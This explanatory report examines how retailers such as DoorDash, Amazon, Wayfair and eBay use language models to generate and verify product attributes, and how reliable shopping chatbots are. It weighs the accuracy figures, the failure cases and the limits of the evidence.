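The delivery company DoorDash uses language models to fill in missing product attributes. In *TRACE*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the system has enriched 31 million products. One model proposes a value and cites evidence from the catalogue, product images or web pages about exactly the same product. It is instructed to leave the value blank if the evidence is insufficient. A second model checks each proposal against the evidence before publication.

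For 500 grocery and alcohol products, people judged 98.2% of the proposed attribute values correct. The system proposed values for 74.7% of the requested attributes, so its accuracy came partly from leaving the others blank.

At first, the second model could only pass or fail a value. In 87.8% of its disagreements with the human reviewers, it had rejected a correct value. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a category for plausible values that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, which the system publishes if the first model was confident enough. This fills more of the catalogue, but it could also let through guessed values, such as a zip.

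In a randomised test, showing the added attributes to shoppers increased purchases by 0.48% and reduced the rate of missing or incorrect items by 1.08%. The rate of missing or incorrect items is closer to a measure of accuracy than clicks are. However, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not isolate the effect of the second model's checks.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement at Amazon in *CatalogAgent*, where the checking model rejected 4.89 million generated values but still approved a zip closure for pull-on leggings. A small zipped pocket had misled both models. Feedback from sellers revealed such errors, but sellers aren't a reliable check either. When they disputed the fit of a garment, the stronger language model that settles these disputes rejected 76.6% of their proposed values as wrong.

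*SynthAVE* (2026) reports that the main risk with a panel of language models is that it will approve unsupported values. One wall clock's description had no information about an alarm, so the correct value was "unknown", but the panel approved "false".

High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In *Auto prompting without training labels* (2025), a language model checked catalogue values with an accuracy of 93.17% and an F1 score of 96.24%. But 88.5% of the 13,725 values were already correct, so approving every value would have been 88.5% accurate. These figures imply that the model approved about half of the wrong values.

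Even a faithful generator repeats any errors in the catalogue. The furniture retailer Wayfair uses OpenAI's models to correct such errors. A screenshot in OpenAI (2026) shows that the system changed a coffee table's listed wood from walnut to pine. The product title still describes the table as walnut, so a generator given both would have contradictory source data.

When its confidence is high, Wayfair's system applies a correction directly and notifies the supplier. Uncertain or high-risk changes need the supplier's approval first, and staff inspect samples of the output. In June, PYMNTS's *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (2026) reported a total of 2.5 million corrected tags on more than one million products. OpenAI's page from September gives a figure of 11 million, which it describes once as product details and once as products.

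Neither account includes the number of corrections that were right. In a controlled test, the corrected products appeared in front of shoppers more often and got more clicks, but these are again measures of sales potential. OpenAI also has an interest in the result because it sells the models.

### Wrong listings on large marketplaces

Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature lets shoppers order from independent shops through Amazon's app. Amazon builds the listings from the shops' public web pages, sometimes without the owners' knowledge. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports that a Californian stationery shop's vinyl sticker appeared with a photo of trousers, which the shop had never sold. After Amazon said it had removed the shop's listings, the owner still found fragments with jumbled titles and descriptions.

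The owner of another stationery business told Bloomberg Law (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026) that customers had complained and that the automatically generated listings did not always match the products. Two retailers received orders for items that were out of stock or that Amazon had mispriced and mislabelled, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent*.

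These cases show harm to shops and customers, but not whether a text generator caused it. The wrong photo could have come from a faulty match between web pages, and Amazon says it doesn't generate images of the brands' products. It does reserve the right to change titles and descriptions, according to seller guidance quoted in Morton's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*. The stationery shop's owner collected 145 survey responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. These responses indicate the scale of the dispute, but not how many descriptions were false.

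eBay's "Magical Listing" tool identifies an item from a photo, then fills in the title and attributes, so an error can occur before the tool generates any text. Morton (2026) reports in *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* that the tool mistook a sea turtle mousepad for a ceramic plaque, which made the title and attributes wrong too.

eBay's chief executive credits the tool with 50% more listings per seller in the US, while one seller said that correcting its mistakes took about three times as long as the old process. On the Amazon Seller Forums, another seller complained that Amazon's listing tool had suggested "mistral-3-1" as a product's model name, which looks like the name of a language model. Such anecdotes reveal errors that a benchmark might not include, but they give no idea of how common those errors are.

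### Shopping assistants

Chatbots that recommend products choose a product instead of describing one from a specification. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) tested seven models on 149 requests for cars with a particular drivetrain or transmission. They checked the recommended cars against official records and manufacturers' specifications. Of 3,129 answers, 356 met the requirement and 34 conflicted with it. The other 2,739 were unresolved or fell into separate categories.

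The confirmed conflicts make up 1.1% of all answers but 8.7% of those with a clear verdict, so the true rate is very uncertain. Half of the conflicts came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. The two larger models may still have made errors, because most of their answers had no clear verdict either. The check also covers only whether the car suited the request, so it would miss an invented feature attributed to a suitable car.

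Product.ai, a start-up that checks product claims and so has a commercial interest in finding errors, reported a much higher figure. It asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions, five times each, and found a repeatable factual conflict in 86% of the questions, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The test produced 8,794 answers, giving each question about 40 chances to produce a conflict, so 86% is not the error rate of a single answer. When the company checked 913 prices, 85% matched the current listing. The chatbots were answering open questions, so neither figure measures how often a model invents attributes when a shop gives it a specification.

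Assistants may also be able to find errors in existing listings. Researchers at Columbia Law School found that Amazon's and Walmart's assistants could spot products that were marketed as American-made although other information indicated they were imported. The companies were not using this ability to flag the listings, according to Retail Gazette's *Amazon and Walmart AI ‘can spot false Made in USA claims’* (2026). Amazon disputes the researchers' conclusions, as Callahan (2026) reports in *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle 'Made in USA' claims*.
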